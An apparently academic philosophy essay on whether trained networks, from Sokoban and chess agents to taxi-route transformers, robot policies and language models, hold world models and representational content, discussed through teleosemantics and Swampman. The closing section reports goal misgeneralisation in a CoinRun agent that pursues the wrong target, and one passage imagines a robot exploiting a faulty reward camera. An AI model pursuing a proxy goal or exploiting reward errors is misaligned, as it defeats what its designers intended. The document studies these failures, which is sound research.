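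The network can also look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output didn't. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and got similar though somewhat weaker results, so the look-ahead was still working. The late layers tended to replace the correct move, often a sacrifice, with a safer one. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

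An intervention can therefore show that a state influences a policy without showing that it determines what the policy does. This is compatible with the guidance theory, because that theory concerns how a system standardly uses a state. But a probe that reads the correct move from the network's activations would be a poor predictor of the move the network is about to play.

### The taxi network and its street map

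In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued that a network can navigate well without a coherent map. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn of a taxi route through Manhattan from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. A trained network can then produce a route by following its own predictions, so this is a form of behaviour cloning with the destination as the goal. Some networks learned from shortest or nearly shortest routes, and others from random walks.

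The best network, trained on random walks, chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from its choices, the map looked nothing like Manhattan. They also tested detours by sometimes replacing a network's turn with another legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. In the hardest version, the replacement was the legal turn that the network ranked lowest. Detours made all the networks worse, though the one trained on random walks performed best.

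Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and found a much better map than its behaviour suggested. They calculated a characteristic activation pattern for each of about 4,500 intersections. For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, these patterns identified the taxi's location at least 90% of the time. They then "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the pattern for its current intersection and adding the pattern for one next to the destination. In 200 test scenes, the network chose the right turn for the new location 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% with the patterns of random intersections.

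The network also seems to encode where turns lead. When the researchers inserted the pattern for an intersection and then gave the network a turn, the pattern that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection for 76.6% of the streets. That is a world model in the narrow sense, though an imperfect one. Because the test gives the network a turn as if the taxi had already made it, the result shows how the network could keep track of the taxi but doesn't show that it compares turns before choosing one.

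The network chooses turns partly by using what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, which encodes the direction of the destination. The taxi headed north when they set the compass to north, and when they removed the compass, it still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. A network with such a compass and a record of legal turns can guide a taxi without planning.

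The network's map is good, but the reconstructed one looked bad because the network squeezes thousands of intersection patterns into a small part of its activations, where they overlap. On long and unusual rides, the signal for the taxi's real location can weaken until the pattern for another intersection is stronger. The network may then choose a turn that would be legal at the wrong intersection but is impossible at the real one. In about a quarter of the illegal turns, a wrong intersection's pattern was stronger than the real one's, and removing it eliminated 55% of the probability of an illegal turn.

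The network sometimes gets the taxi's location wrong without anyone editing its activations, and the wrong location helps explain a bad turn. Harding's misrepresentation criterion requires this kind of error.

Beckmann and colleagues say that the network meets two philosophical conditions for representing the world: its structure matches the world's, and it uses that match. The evidence for the match is strong. Teleporting the taxi is a weaker test of use, because it changes the taxi's place on the map but leaves the map as it was. A better test of the two-factor theory would disturb the relations among the intersections and see whether the taxi got lost.

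In the reanalysis, the random-walk network's success on the detour test rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, even when the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the taxi's true location. The two networks trained on shortest and nearly shortest routes did far worse. The patterns reliably identified just 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, and the networks completed 0.0% and 0.2% of the detour rides, although both had working goal compasses. So Vafa and colleagues seem to have been right about these two networks, which had learned a narrow task without acquiring much of a map.

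### Accurate orbits and the wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also acquired the mechanics behind them. In Newton's theory, two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. The network predicted the paths of planets accurately. The researchers then tested how it extrapolated from a small amount of new information. If it had organised what it knew about orbits around Newton's law, its predictions of the forces should have followed that law. They didn't, and the formula that the researchers fitted to those predictions made no physical sense.

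*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that this failure occurred even in a network the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens. It compares the network to Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits, whereas Newton explained them.

Whether the network lacks a world model depends on the definition. It predicts well how its environment will change, but it seems to lack an understanding of the mechanism, which it would need to predict, for example, what would happen if the sun's mass doubled. Vafa and colleagues found that networks which did better on their extrapolation test also adapted better to new tasks that depended on the same world model, so the difference matters in practice.

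The result tells us less about agents. The network chooses no actions, and a policy might need much less information about the forces around it than a physicist does. The test also measures how the network extrapolates, rather than editing its activations to find out what information it uses. As we saw with the taxi networks, a network's outputs can mislead us about what it contains.

### Robot policies and language-model agents

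Most of these networks are small, and all of them work in games or simulations. Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) says that only a handful of studies have looked inside such models. It patches activations in the parts of two models that generate movements, to find out how those parts use language. The two models differed in their sensitivity to changes in the instruction. In one of them, GR00T N1.7, the amount by which directional wording changed the activations did not reliably indicate how much those activations affected the movement.

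*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) also investigates how robot policies use instructions. It records a successful attempt at a task, substitutes a different instruction at each point where the policy chooses new movements, and reads off the movement that each layer favours. The robot never carries out these movements, so the method can't show how a whole attempt would have gone. Neither this study nor the patching study tests whether a robot policy has a map of its surroundings or predicts the effects of its actions.

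*DexWorldModel* (2026), which proposes a rival approach, describes standard vision-language-action models as "fundamentally reactive" because they go from observations to movements without an explicit predictor. This is a fair description of their design, but it doesn't establish what they learn. The Sokoban network learned part of a predictor even though it wasn't designed with an explicit one.

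There is even less evidence about agents built from language models. Beckmann and colleagues cite studies that found spatial representations in language models and ways of tracking a changing state. They also cite Lepori and colleagues, who found in 2026 that language models can form a representation from their prompt and then fail to use it. But forming a representation while processing text is a much smaller achievement than using one to operate a computer over hundreds of steps. Zhu suggests that language models might learn how the world works from the many descriptions of actions and consequences in their training text. This hypothesis about training is plausible, but it isn't a finding about any agent's activations.

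Jenner and colleagues say that their chess results don't support immediate conclusions about language models. We can't draw such conclusions from the Sokoban results either. Those results show that training without a built-in model can produce planning, so it is reasonable to look for planning in larger agents, but we can't infer from them how often to expect it.

In the table, "indirect" means that the results suggest a world model without isolating one. The last column covers only interventions on the original policy, so it excludes the blind agent's memory transplant.

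| Study | State representation | World model | Planning | Did an intervention show use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wijmans and colleagues, blind navigation | Yes, a rough floor plan | Not isolated | Not shown | Only for memory as a whole |
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | Mainly of future moves | Indirect | Yes, though the evidence of evaluation is mostly examples | Yes |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, Sokoban | Yes, including positions of objects | Partial | Yes | Yes |
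| Jenner and colleagues, chess | Network receives the board as input | Indirect | Look-ahead along one line | Yes |
| Sandmann and colleagues, chess | Network receives the board as input | Indirect | Look-ahead, which later layers can override | Yes, but it doesn't always decide the move |
| Vafa and colleagues (2024), taxi routes | Poor, judging by behaviour | Poor, judging by behaviour | Not shown | No |
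| Beckmann and colleagues, random-walk taxi network | Yes | Yes, but imperfect | Not shown | Yes, for location and compass |
| Beckmann and colleagues, shortest-route taxi networks | Weak | Weak | Not shown | Mainly for the compass |
| Vafa and colleagues (2025), orbits | Not isolated | Predicts orbits, but not by Newton's laws | Does not apply | No |
| *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, robot policies | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Only for language |

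## Whether training gives internal states functions

The Sokoban network stores plans and the taxi network tracks its location, and editing these states changes what the networks do. On a teleosemantic theory, the states are representations only if they also have functions, which, apart from deliberate design, could come only from training. Philosophers developed the theory for animals such as frogs and bees, whose internal states get their functions mainly from natural selection. A teleosemanticist therefore has to show that training can also give internal states functions.

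### What one update does

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the dock robot can only turn left or right, and that a single weight w connects unit U to the choice. The probability of a left turn is σ(wu), where u is U's activation and σ is the function a linear probe uses to turn a score into a probability. At first w is 0, so the robot turns left half the time whatever U does. One of the simplest reinforcement-learning rules then changes the weight by

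Δw = ηR × ∂ log π(a | h) / ∂w

Here R is the reward that followed the action, η sets the step size, and the derivative gives the direction to move w to make that action more probable. Suppose U is active (u = 1), the robot turns left, and it then reaches the dock. R is 1 and the derivative is 0.5, so with η = 1 the weight rises to 0.5. The next time U is active, the probability of a left turn is 0.62. If the robot turns left and never reaches the dock, R is 0 and the weight doesn't change. The weight also doesn't change if U was inactive, even if the robot reached the dock, because the derivative is then 0.

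Over many attempts, w grows because U tends to be active when a left turn leads to the dock. In much the same way, Dretske's animal learns to reach for a peanut when a light comes on.

In supervised learning, the training data include a correct output for every input. The algorithm calculates the loss L, a measure of how far the network's output was from the correct one, and changes each weight by −η ∂L/∂w, which lowers the loss if the step is small. Goldstein and Levinstein compare this with natural selection, because weights that reduce errors tend to survive training, as traits that help animals reproduce tend to survive in a population. They therefore take the function of a configuration of weights to depend on its role in reducing the loss. They point out that mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights towards lower loss, but they don't think this matters, because both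 processes provide a standard for telling normal from abnormal performance.

Another difference looks more troublesome for the etiological theory, on which a heart has the function of pumping because earlier hearts pumped. A supervised update calculates what a small change to a weight would do, then moves the weight to a value the network may never have used, so the new value can't exist because of its own past effects. The best answer is that the function comes from what happens afterwards, when the value persists because of what it does. Later updates leave a useful weight roughly where it is and push it back if it drifts. Many training procedures also shrink every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the rest of the update keeps restoring it.

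Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes training similarly, as preserving combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifying the others. But something can't have a function just because its effects help it persist. A leak in a gas hose might persist because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, and nobody thinks that poisoning people is the leak's function. Shea excludes such cases by holding that only certain processes, including learning from feedback, can give things functions, on the grounds that these processes enable complex systems to produce outcomes robustly. Butlin adds that learning itself has a function, because it evolved or because engineers designed it.

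| Process | What varies | What decides which variations last | What lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Traits across a population | Number of offspring | Genes and the traits they produce |
| An animal's learning from reward | Its behaviour on different occasions | Food or some other payoff | Dispositions to behave |
| Supervised learning | Weights, in directions the algorithm calculates | Distance from a given answer | Weights |
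| Reinforcement learning | Actions the policy tries, and then weights | The reward that follows | Weights |

Reinforcement learning is closer than supervised learning to the biological cases, because the robot tries both turns and their consequences determine which one is reinforced.

### From lasting weights to passing activations

Training preserves weights, but the candidates for representation are mostly activations, which change with each input. A burst of activity in U didn't exist before the input that produced it, so it can't have survived selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue about selection in terms of weights but hold that activations have truth conditions, so they need a way to connect the two.

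Millikan's theory explains how a brief burst of activity can have a function. A slap of a beaver's tail is also brief, but evolution preserved the mechanisms that produce slaps and respond to them, and each slap gets its content from the rule by which those mechanisms worked. In the robot, training preserved the weights leading into U and from U to the wheels. Together they form a circuit that disposes the robot to turn left in certain conditions, and each burst of activity gets its function from that circuit. New patterns can have content in the same way. A bee can dance a direction that no bee has danced before, and a network can produce an activation pattern that never occurred in training. The pattern can still represent something if it falls under a rule that helped the network during training.

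Many states in a trained network won't have acquired a function. A probe can already decode much information from the activations of a network with random weights, and training may leave some of those weights unchanged because nothing later in the network uses them. A state that persists this way is like a harmless gene that spreads because it sits next to a useful one. If a later layer comes to rely on the state, training has recruited it, which is how an indicator gets its function on Dretske's view. Researchers could test for recruitment by removing the state from copies of the network saved during training and seeing when its removal began to harm performance. Interventions on the finished network give only indirect evidence of recruitment.

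### Functions without goals

Butlin is mainly interested in what makes something an agent. He starts from Dretske's view that a system acts when an internal state causes its behaviour and the system learned to behave that way in that state partly because the state correlated with something in its environment. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets this condition. So does AlexNet, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, even though it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Some pattern of its activations correlates with pictures of pandas, and training preserves the link from that pattern to the output "panda" because of the correlation.

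Butlin argues that AlexNet's training lacks any sensitivity to what its outputs bring about. Its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and the feedback simply specifies the correct label. A reinforcement learner gets a reward and a new situation, which its own action helped to produce. One of his examples is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games at a human level. It estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and after each action it adjusts its estimate in the direction of

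R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action available there, and γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the dock robot learned this way, with every estimate starting at 0, γ = 0.9, and each adjustment covering half the difference. The first time the robot turns left and then rolls into the dock, its estimate for rolling forward rises to 0.5, but its estimate for the turn stays at 0. The second time, the turn leads to a state where the estimate for rolling forward is already 0.5, so the estimate for the turn rises to 0.225, even though turning never brings a reward directly.

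Butlin concludes that reinforcement learning produces goals and supervised learning doesn't. On his account, a system has a goal if its learning uses information about how its outputs affect its later inputs and has the function of increasing some form of feedback over whole episodes. A program that chooses among slot machines with fixed odds therefore isn't generally an agent, because its choices don't change its situation. A policy remains an agent after engineers freeze its weights, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning.

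Teleosemantics requires functions, which a system can have without having goals. Butlin's account allows the parts of a supervised network to have functions, since feedback stabilised them too. AlexNet's panda pattern could therefore represent something even though AlexNet has no goals. The difference between the two kinds of training still matters for content, because it affects what counts as success.

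### Imitation, then reward

Suppose the engineers train the simplified robot by behaviour cloning, a form of supervised learning, on recordings of people driving it. In one recording, U is active and the driver turns left. With the same starting weight and step size, the update is again 0.5, so the weight ends at the same value as before. It rose in the earlier case because the turn led to the dock, but here it rises because a person turned left, and it would have risen by the same amount if the turn had not led to the dock.

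Butlin discusses a network of this kind, which is trained by supervised learning to mimic a reinforcement learner. He denies that the mimic is an agent. The usefulness of the outputs explains why the training data are as they are, but the mimic's learning is not sensitive to that usefulness.

The difference affects content when the drivers make mistakes. Suppose there is a second green lamp, on a shelf, that fools the drivers one time in ten. A robot that copies them well will also drive to the shelf then, and its loss will be lower for doing so. A consumer-based theorist asks what had to be the case for U's left turns to succeed in training. Strictly, the answer is that the driver turned left, or perhaps that the driver believed the dock was on the left. If the drivers never made mistakes, it would be more reasonable to explain the success by the dock's position, because that would be why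 they turned.

Engineers often train an agent to imitate demonstrations first and then continue training it with rewards. The second stage can give U a function that the first did not. Trips to the dock now earn a point and trips to the shelf earn nothing, so later updates preserve U's connection to the wheels because it takes the agent to the dock. A theorist who counts only recent selection, as some do for penguins' flippers, would determine U's function from this second stage alone.

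But the reward stage has to make a difference. Many algorithms subtract the average reward before each update, so if the cloned policy already reached the dock every time, all the updates would be zero and the rewards would have selected nothing. The engineers would have trained the robot with rewards, but U would still be entirely a product of copying.

### Language models as the test case

A language model also begins by copying, since it learns to predict the next word of text that people wrote. Butlin argues that models trained only this way are not agents, because their outputs during training don't affect their inputs. Their states could still have functions. The difficulty, according to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), is whether those functions could be "world-involving", that is, directed at particular things in the world and not only at text.

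Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), which first circulated in 2023, that the internal states of language models could be about the world. For a state to be about something, they say, it must carry information about that thing and have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying this information. They think states learned from text can meet the first condition, because the people who wrote the text live in the world, and because we too learn about quarks and ancient cities through long chains of testimony and instruments.

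For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, a later stage of training that aims to make the model helpful, harmless and accurate, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. If a state survives this stage because it helps the model give true answers, its success depends on how the world is. They suggest more tentatively that predicting text might sometimes be enough, especially in formal domains such as board games, where keeping track of the board helps a model predict the next move. Goldstein and Levinstein claim more broadly that a model could represent the world as a means to predicting the next word.

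*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, takes the opposite view. It argues that the activations of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics, roughly which words go with which, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. In an invented example, raters wrongly believe that a bridge opened in 1932, when it opened in 1934. They will reward the answer "1932", and training will preserve whatever states produce it, much as the cloned robot learns to visit the shelf. The paper still holds that a system can have some kinds of competence relevant to the world, including understanding, without states directed at the world.

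Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article appeared in 2026.) Cojocariu grants that training is genuine selection but argues that it selects a language model's states for producing text that satisfies people. A frog that misses flies goes hungry, so the world that its states represent also determines whether they survive. The raters know about the world, but the model receives a number that expresses their verdict on some text, so its connection to the world derives from theirs. Cojocariu adds that a fly in view controls the frog's detector, whereas real fires are only remote causes of a language model's weights.

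In his example, settlers take a language model to Mars. They soon use the word "outside" differently, because going outside without protection would kill them. The model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars. This bad advice doesn't show that the model's states had no content. On Millikan's theory, a frog in a laboratory full of pellets still represents flies, though it does so falsely, and a model whose states were about Earth would likewise give bad advice on Mars.

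A reward that depends on someone else's beliefs doesn't seem to prevent a state from representing the world either. A sniffer dog learns from treats that its handler gives according to his own belief about which suitcase contains the explosive. We would still say that the dog's state is about explosives and not about the handler's beliefs, partly because the handler usually planted the sample himself and is rarely wrong, and partly because the dog can smell the explosive, so its state can be right when the handler is mistaken. A text-only model has no such access to the bridge, and can learn when it opened only from what people have written. "What people believe" is therefore a serious alternative to "what is true" as the content of its states. This alternative is less plausible where raters check answers against good evidence, or where developers automatically reward a model for writing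 code that passes tests.

Some researchers try to connect a model to the world through the structure of its activations. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who trained linear probes on the language model Llama-2 and recovered the locations of places and the dates of events. When the places are plotted, they form a recognisable map. But a photograph also preserves the structure of a scene, and Cojocariu denies that preserving structure makes the photograph refer to anything. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, agrees that a structural match alone isn't enough, and says it can ground content only if the model exploits it in a way that explains success at a task. Williams thinks text-based models might meet this condition. The obstacle is that their tasks seem to concern only text.

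An internal map helps a model continue a document only as far as the document's author got the geography right. When the task is to say correctly which of two cities is further north, success depends on the geography itself. So a structural theory still needs an account of what counts as success.

Researchers measure similarity between models by checking whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, which doesn't establish what either model's states are about. Landau and Keren also report that much of the apparent similarity disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected for the extra accidental matches that large models produce.

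### How representation gets started

Even if teleosemantics assigns the right contents to representations, it might not explain how any system came to have them. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, makes this objection to several theories of mind without proposing a replacement. Wu accepts that a network's activations can compress regularities in data, but holds that representation requires more. The system must use a state in a way that is sensitive to what the state is about, and the state must be capable of being wrong in a way that the system's own organisation registers.

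Wu agrees that natural selection can operate before there are any representations, but thinks the problem lies in the requirement of "downstream use". A state gets content from its history of selection only if it was already part of an organisation that used it for guidance, and an account of the origin of representation has to explain how such an organisation first arose.

Training is a good test of this objection because engineers can save a network's weights after every update. Before training, U's activity does not affect the simplified robot's turns. After one successful attempt, it makes a left turn somewhat more likely, and after many it produces one reliably. We can describe each step in terms of weights, actions and rewards, without supposing that the wheels' controller treats U as being about anything. The objection therefore seems weak against Millikan's theory, which requires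 consumers only to respond to a state. Wu can insist that the system recognise its errors, but this is close to Bickhard's requirement, which Millikan's theory does not impose.

Part of the objection still holds. Teleosemantics doesn't specify which update made U a representation, and there may be no such update. U may acquire its function gradually, just as Butlin says reinforcement learners gradually become agents. Even before training, the robot has a good deal of organisation, including outputs connected to its wheels and an algorithm that responds to rewards. The engineers provided this organisation, and training explains only how U came to play a part in it.

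A commenter on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper objects that engineers also tune ordinary industrial controllers until they work, so it is unclear what makes a trained network special. The two may not differ with respect to functions. Whether the controller represents anything would then depend on further conditions, such as Shea's requirement that a system produce its outcome robustly.

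### Rewards from the environment

The reward-trained dock robot is an easier case than a language model because it learns by acting in the room and gets its point for touching the dock, regardless of what any driver or rater believes. To explain why training kept U's connection to the wheels, we have to mention where the dock was. The robot doesn't need its dock the way a frog needs flies, since the engineers chose the reward, but on Shea's theory, learning from feedback can confer functions even when survival isn't at stake.

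Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that giving a language model a camera or a robot body is enough to connect its states to the world. They are more optimistic about recent vision-language-action models because they say training these models couples perception, action and success. But the models are trained partly by behavior cloning, in which a policy learns to copy recorded movements, and any success in a recording belonged to whoever was controlling the robot. If the engineers kept only the recordings in which the robot completed its task, success would at least have influenced what the policy copied.

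Training in simulation raises another difficulty. For DQN, the game is the real environment, so if one of its states helps it hit a ball, the relevant ball is the one on the screen. But if the dock robot had learned in a simulated room, a simulated dock, which is just numbers in a program, would explain its rewards. If U's function were to track that simulated dock, U would be false in the real room even when it steered the robot straight to its charger.

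That verdict is hard to accept, but there are several ways to avoid it. U could represent something both rooms share, such as the direction of a goal. Further training in the real room could give U a new function. Or, since Shea allows design to confer functions, the engineers' purpose in building the simulation could make U's function concern the real dock. Relying on design is the simplest option, but it makes the meaning of a trained state depend partly on what its engineers intended. The same choice arises for the blind navigation agents, which learned in virtual copies of real houses.

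Rewards can also be indirect. Suppose the dock has no contact sensor, and the robot gets its point when a ceiling camera registers it as docked. Training then preserves whatever makes the camera register docking, and the dock matters only because the camera is usually accurate. On Papineau's idea of a specific function, the steering system's function can still be to reach the dock, because awarding the point is the camera's function. This becomes less convincing the more often the camera makes mistakes that the robot can learn to exploit. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a network's contents might not match human concepts at all. With a faulty camera, for example, U might come to represent the direction of anything that the camera mistakes for a docked robot, and we have no word for that category.

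## Where the two accounts assign different contents

If training gave the dock robot's states functions, we can try to work out what those states represent from either its history or its present behaviour. The two methods usually give the same answer, as Anderson expects. When an animal's representations work properly, a state tends to vary with its object, support correct inferences about it and guide action towards it, and natural selection helps explain all of this. A theorist who starts from any one of these relations will probably arrive at the same object. The robot with the charging sensor is an easy case, because on both Millikan's theory and the guidance theory, U means that the dock is on the left.

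The theories come apart when two systems behave alike but have different histories, or when one system keeps its history while its surroundings change.

### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an exact physical duplicate of himself, Swampman, forming by accident in a swamp. Swampman talks like Davidson, and Davidson's friends can't tell them apart. But no process of selection, learning or design produced him. On an etiological theory his parts therefore have no functions, so on a teleosemantic theory his brain states have no content and he has no beliefs.

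Many people find it incredible that nothing in Swampman's head would be true or false when he looks at a tree in front of him. Some of his other apparent thoughts would go wrong on any view, since he can't remember a childhood he didn't have, and the house he sets off for isn't his.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects part of the resistance to the historical requirement with consciousness. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, which already looks like a state with content. Dretske denies that Swampman would be conscious. Shea allows that a swamp human might have conscious states with content, and defends the historical requirement only for simpler processes. With robots, we can ask whether history matters without first settling whether they feel anything.

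Dretske imagines a storm in a junkyard that happens to assemble an exact replica of his old car, except that the needle of its "gas gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. He argues that the gauge can't be broken, though we might call it that, because nothing ever gave its needle the function of showing the fuel level. He thinks we should revise our intuitions about Swampman in the same way. He seems right about the gauge, but someone could agree and still think that beliefs don't depend on functions.

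### Copied weights and lucky weights

Suppose the engineers copy the trained robot's weights into a second robot of the same design. The second robot has never earned a reward, yet it drives to its dock on the first attempt. On Millikan's account, its states can still have meaning because the copied weights inherit their function from the originals. Her definition of a proper function, as Anderson quotes it, covers an item that reproduces earlier items and exists because those items performed the function. The engineers copied the weights because those weights took the first robot to its dock. Swampman inherits no function because he resembles Davidson only by coincidence.

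Shea's theory gives the same result for a different reason. The second robot hasn't learned anything, but the engineers installed its weights so that it would reach the dock, and Shea counts design as a source of functions.

Now suppose a third robot has the same weights by chance. Engineers usually start training from random weights, and this robot's happen to match the trained ones exactly. For a network with 3.5 million weights, this will never happen. Even if each weight could take only two values, the odds against one particular combination would have more than a million digits. Papineau relies on this sort of improbability. He compares teleosemantics to the discovery that water is H₂O, which a story about some other liquid that behaves like water doesn't refute. A theory of content has to fit the actual world, which has no swamp people.

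This reply works less well for parts of networks. If the simplified robot's single weight started at 0.5, the robot would already turn left 62% of the time when U was active, before any training. Small pieces of useful wiring like this must turn up by chance in random networks all the time, so they are not miracles. A teleosemanticist has to say, and can say consistently, that such a piece has no function until feedback begins to preserve it, and that it would never acquire one that way if the engineers froze the weights before training.

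The three robots are alike under the guidance theory because each uses U in the same way. Anderson extends the point with a variation on his water-bug example. Lightning destroys the agent's ordinary concept of water bugs, and half a second later a burst of gamma radiation happens to create an identical one. Anderson holds that the agent still represents water bugs. On a strictly historical theory, it no longer does, although nobody could discover this by studying its behaviour afterwards.

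### Can a system without a history fail?

Shea thinks Millikan and Papineau accept the right result for the wrong reasons. Millikan argues that Swampman doesn't belong to the human species, which is a historical kind, so what we know about humans doesn't carry over to him. Shea replies that Swampman would still fall under gravity as humans do, so we need a reason to think that content depends on the historical kind when falling doesn't. He also thinks Papineau concedes too much by allowing that we could explain behaviour equally well from present properties alone.

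Shea's argument uses a device very like the dock robot. The device moves along a line until it reaches a point T, where there is a power source, and it returns to T if someone pushes it away. An earthquake in an engineer's workshop assembles a copy by chance. Before the copy has ever recharged, a random event changes one of its internal settings, and it now heads just as reliably for a different point, T′. Shea says that nothing about the copy so far determines whether it has made a mistake or has a new destination. If it had already recharged at T, and so was still running because it had gone there, heading for T′ would be a failure.

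Shea therefore accepts only a mildly counterintuitive consequence. A swamp system has no content at first, but it starts to acquire some once it learns from feedback or keeps itself going. It is less clear whether a robot with frozen weights could acquire content this way. It no longer learns, and although Shea's example treats recharging as contributing to the device's persistence, his formal definition allows only organisms to get functions from persistence.

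His argument works well against a theory that counts whatever a system reliably does as success. He mentions a guided missile that always lands a kilometre north of its target, which would not count as a mistake under such a theory. The guidance theory can account for some errors, at least in systems that check their results. A robot with a charging sensor, even one assembled by an earthquake, backs away from a lamp when no current flows and tries elsewhere. It is natural to call the first attempt a failure, and we can do so without appealing to the robot's history. The camera-only robot has no such check. If chance assembled one that drove to green lights and another that drove just past them, neither would do anything to suggest that it had gone wrong.

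In the post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Abram Demski tries to keep the idea behind teleosemantics while loosening its tie to biology. On his version, a thing means what it has been optimised to reflect. A state is "historically-optimized" if some process, such as evolution or training, actually optimised it, and "structurally-optimized" if treating it as optimised is a good way to predict it, wherever it came from. Swampman's thoughts are structurally optimised from the start, and may soon become historically optimised too, because his brain will correct them as he looks around.

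Both readings have counterintuitive consequences. Somewhere in the universe, gas particles must briefly drift into the shape "1+1=2", and on the structural reading that pattern means something. On the historical reading, Swampman's first thoughts have no meaning. Demski regards this as more of a choice than a dilemma. James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the post, objected that the structural reading is no longer teleosemantics, because actual history no longer determines content. Demski accepts that this is probably right about how philosophers have used the word. A robot with lucky weights would qualify on the structural reading, so that reading gives the same verdicts as Anderson's account on all three robots.

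### An animal in a twin environment

Anderson also imagines an agent that learned about water bugs on Earth and then finds itself on a twin planet, where the bugs differ from Earth's in some way the agent cannot detect. He thinks the agent's states now represent the twin bugs, because those are the bugs it is dealing with. He says it would be perverse to insist that the states are still about bugs on Earth, or about nothing.

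How much Anderson's account differs from Millikan's here depends on the hidden difference between the bugs. If the agent ate water bugs and the twin bugs nourish it equally well, a consumer-based theorist can say that its states always meant something like "food there", which is true on both planets. The accounts disagree if the difference affects what made the behaviour useful. Suppose the twin bugs lack a vitamin and the agent can't detect its absence. On Millikan's theory, the states that helped the agent's ancestors find nourishment are then false, while Anderson can say that they accurately guide the agent to twin bugs. His answer is less attractive if the missing vitamin slowly kills the agent than if the hidden difference is trivial.

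### Moving the lamp

The dock robot's lamp raises the same question, but with a visible difference. In the evening, after someone has moved the lamp to the bookcase, U's training history is the same as it was that morning. The table shows what the theories imply about this case, if they apply to the robot at all.

| Account | Camera-only robot | Robot with charging sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer-based (Millikan) | "The dock is on the left": false | "The dock is on the left": false |
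| Producer-based (Neander) | "Green light is on the left": true | "Green light is on the left": true |
| Guidance theory | "Green light is on the left": true | "The dock is on the left": in error |

The guidance theory agrees with Neander about the camera-only robot and with Millikan about the other robot. So an appeal to history doesn't by itself determine the content, and people who disagree about history can still agree about U.

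The two robots in the table had different training, which blurs the comparison. To remove this difference, we can take the camera-only robot and add a charging sensor, with a handwritten rule that makes the robot back away from a green light and look for another if no current flows. U's weights and history stay the same. On the guidance theory, U now plausibly represents the dock, whereas on Millikan's theory it represented the dock all along and the sensor gives the robot a way to detect when U is false.

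Anderson would accept this change of content, but it has an odd consequence. If someone unplugged the sensor and deleted the rule each night, then restored both each morning, U would represent the dock during the day and a green light at night.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the attempt. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation,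 in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but seems to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for.

An agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps, and its agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent that ignored the coin. The first agent's small advantage might only mean that it was better at staying alive.

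Millikan's theory doesn't clearly support the claim that the agent falsely represented the coin as being on the right. In training, the coin was always to the right, so no state inside the agent had to vary with its direction. The direction was a constant that stays out of the content, like gravity in the case of the bee's dance. The agent may have had no representation of where the coin was, only a habit of going right that became useless when the coin was moved. U is different because the dock was sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right.

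Varying the coin's position in training gives an agent a changing position to track. Langosco and colleagues found that the problem shrank greatly when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere. But random variation isn't always enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents trained on randomised grid worlds to maximise their average reward still pursued the wrong goal. Methods that focus on regret, the gap between an agent's reward and the best it could have got, were more robust, though not perfect. An agent can have a high average reward despite doing badly in a few rare levels, and those may be the only levels in which the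 coin is not at the right-hand end.

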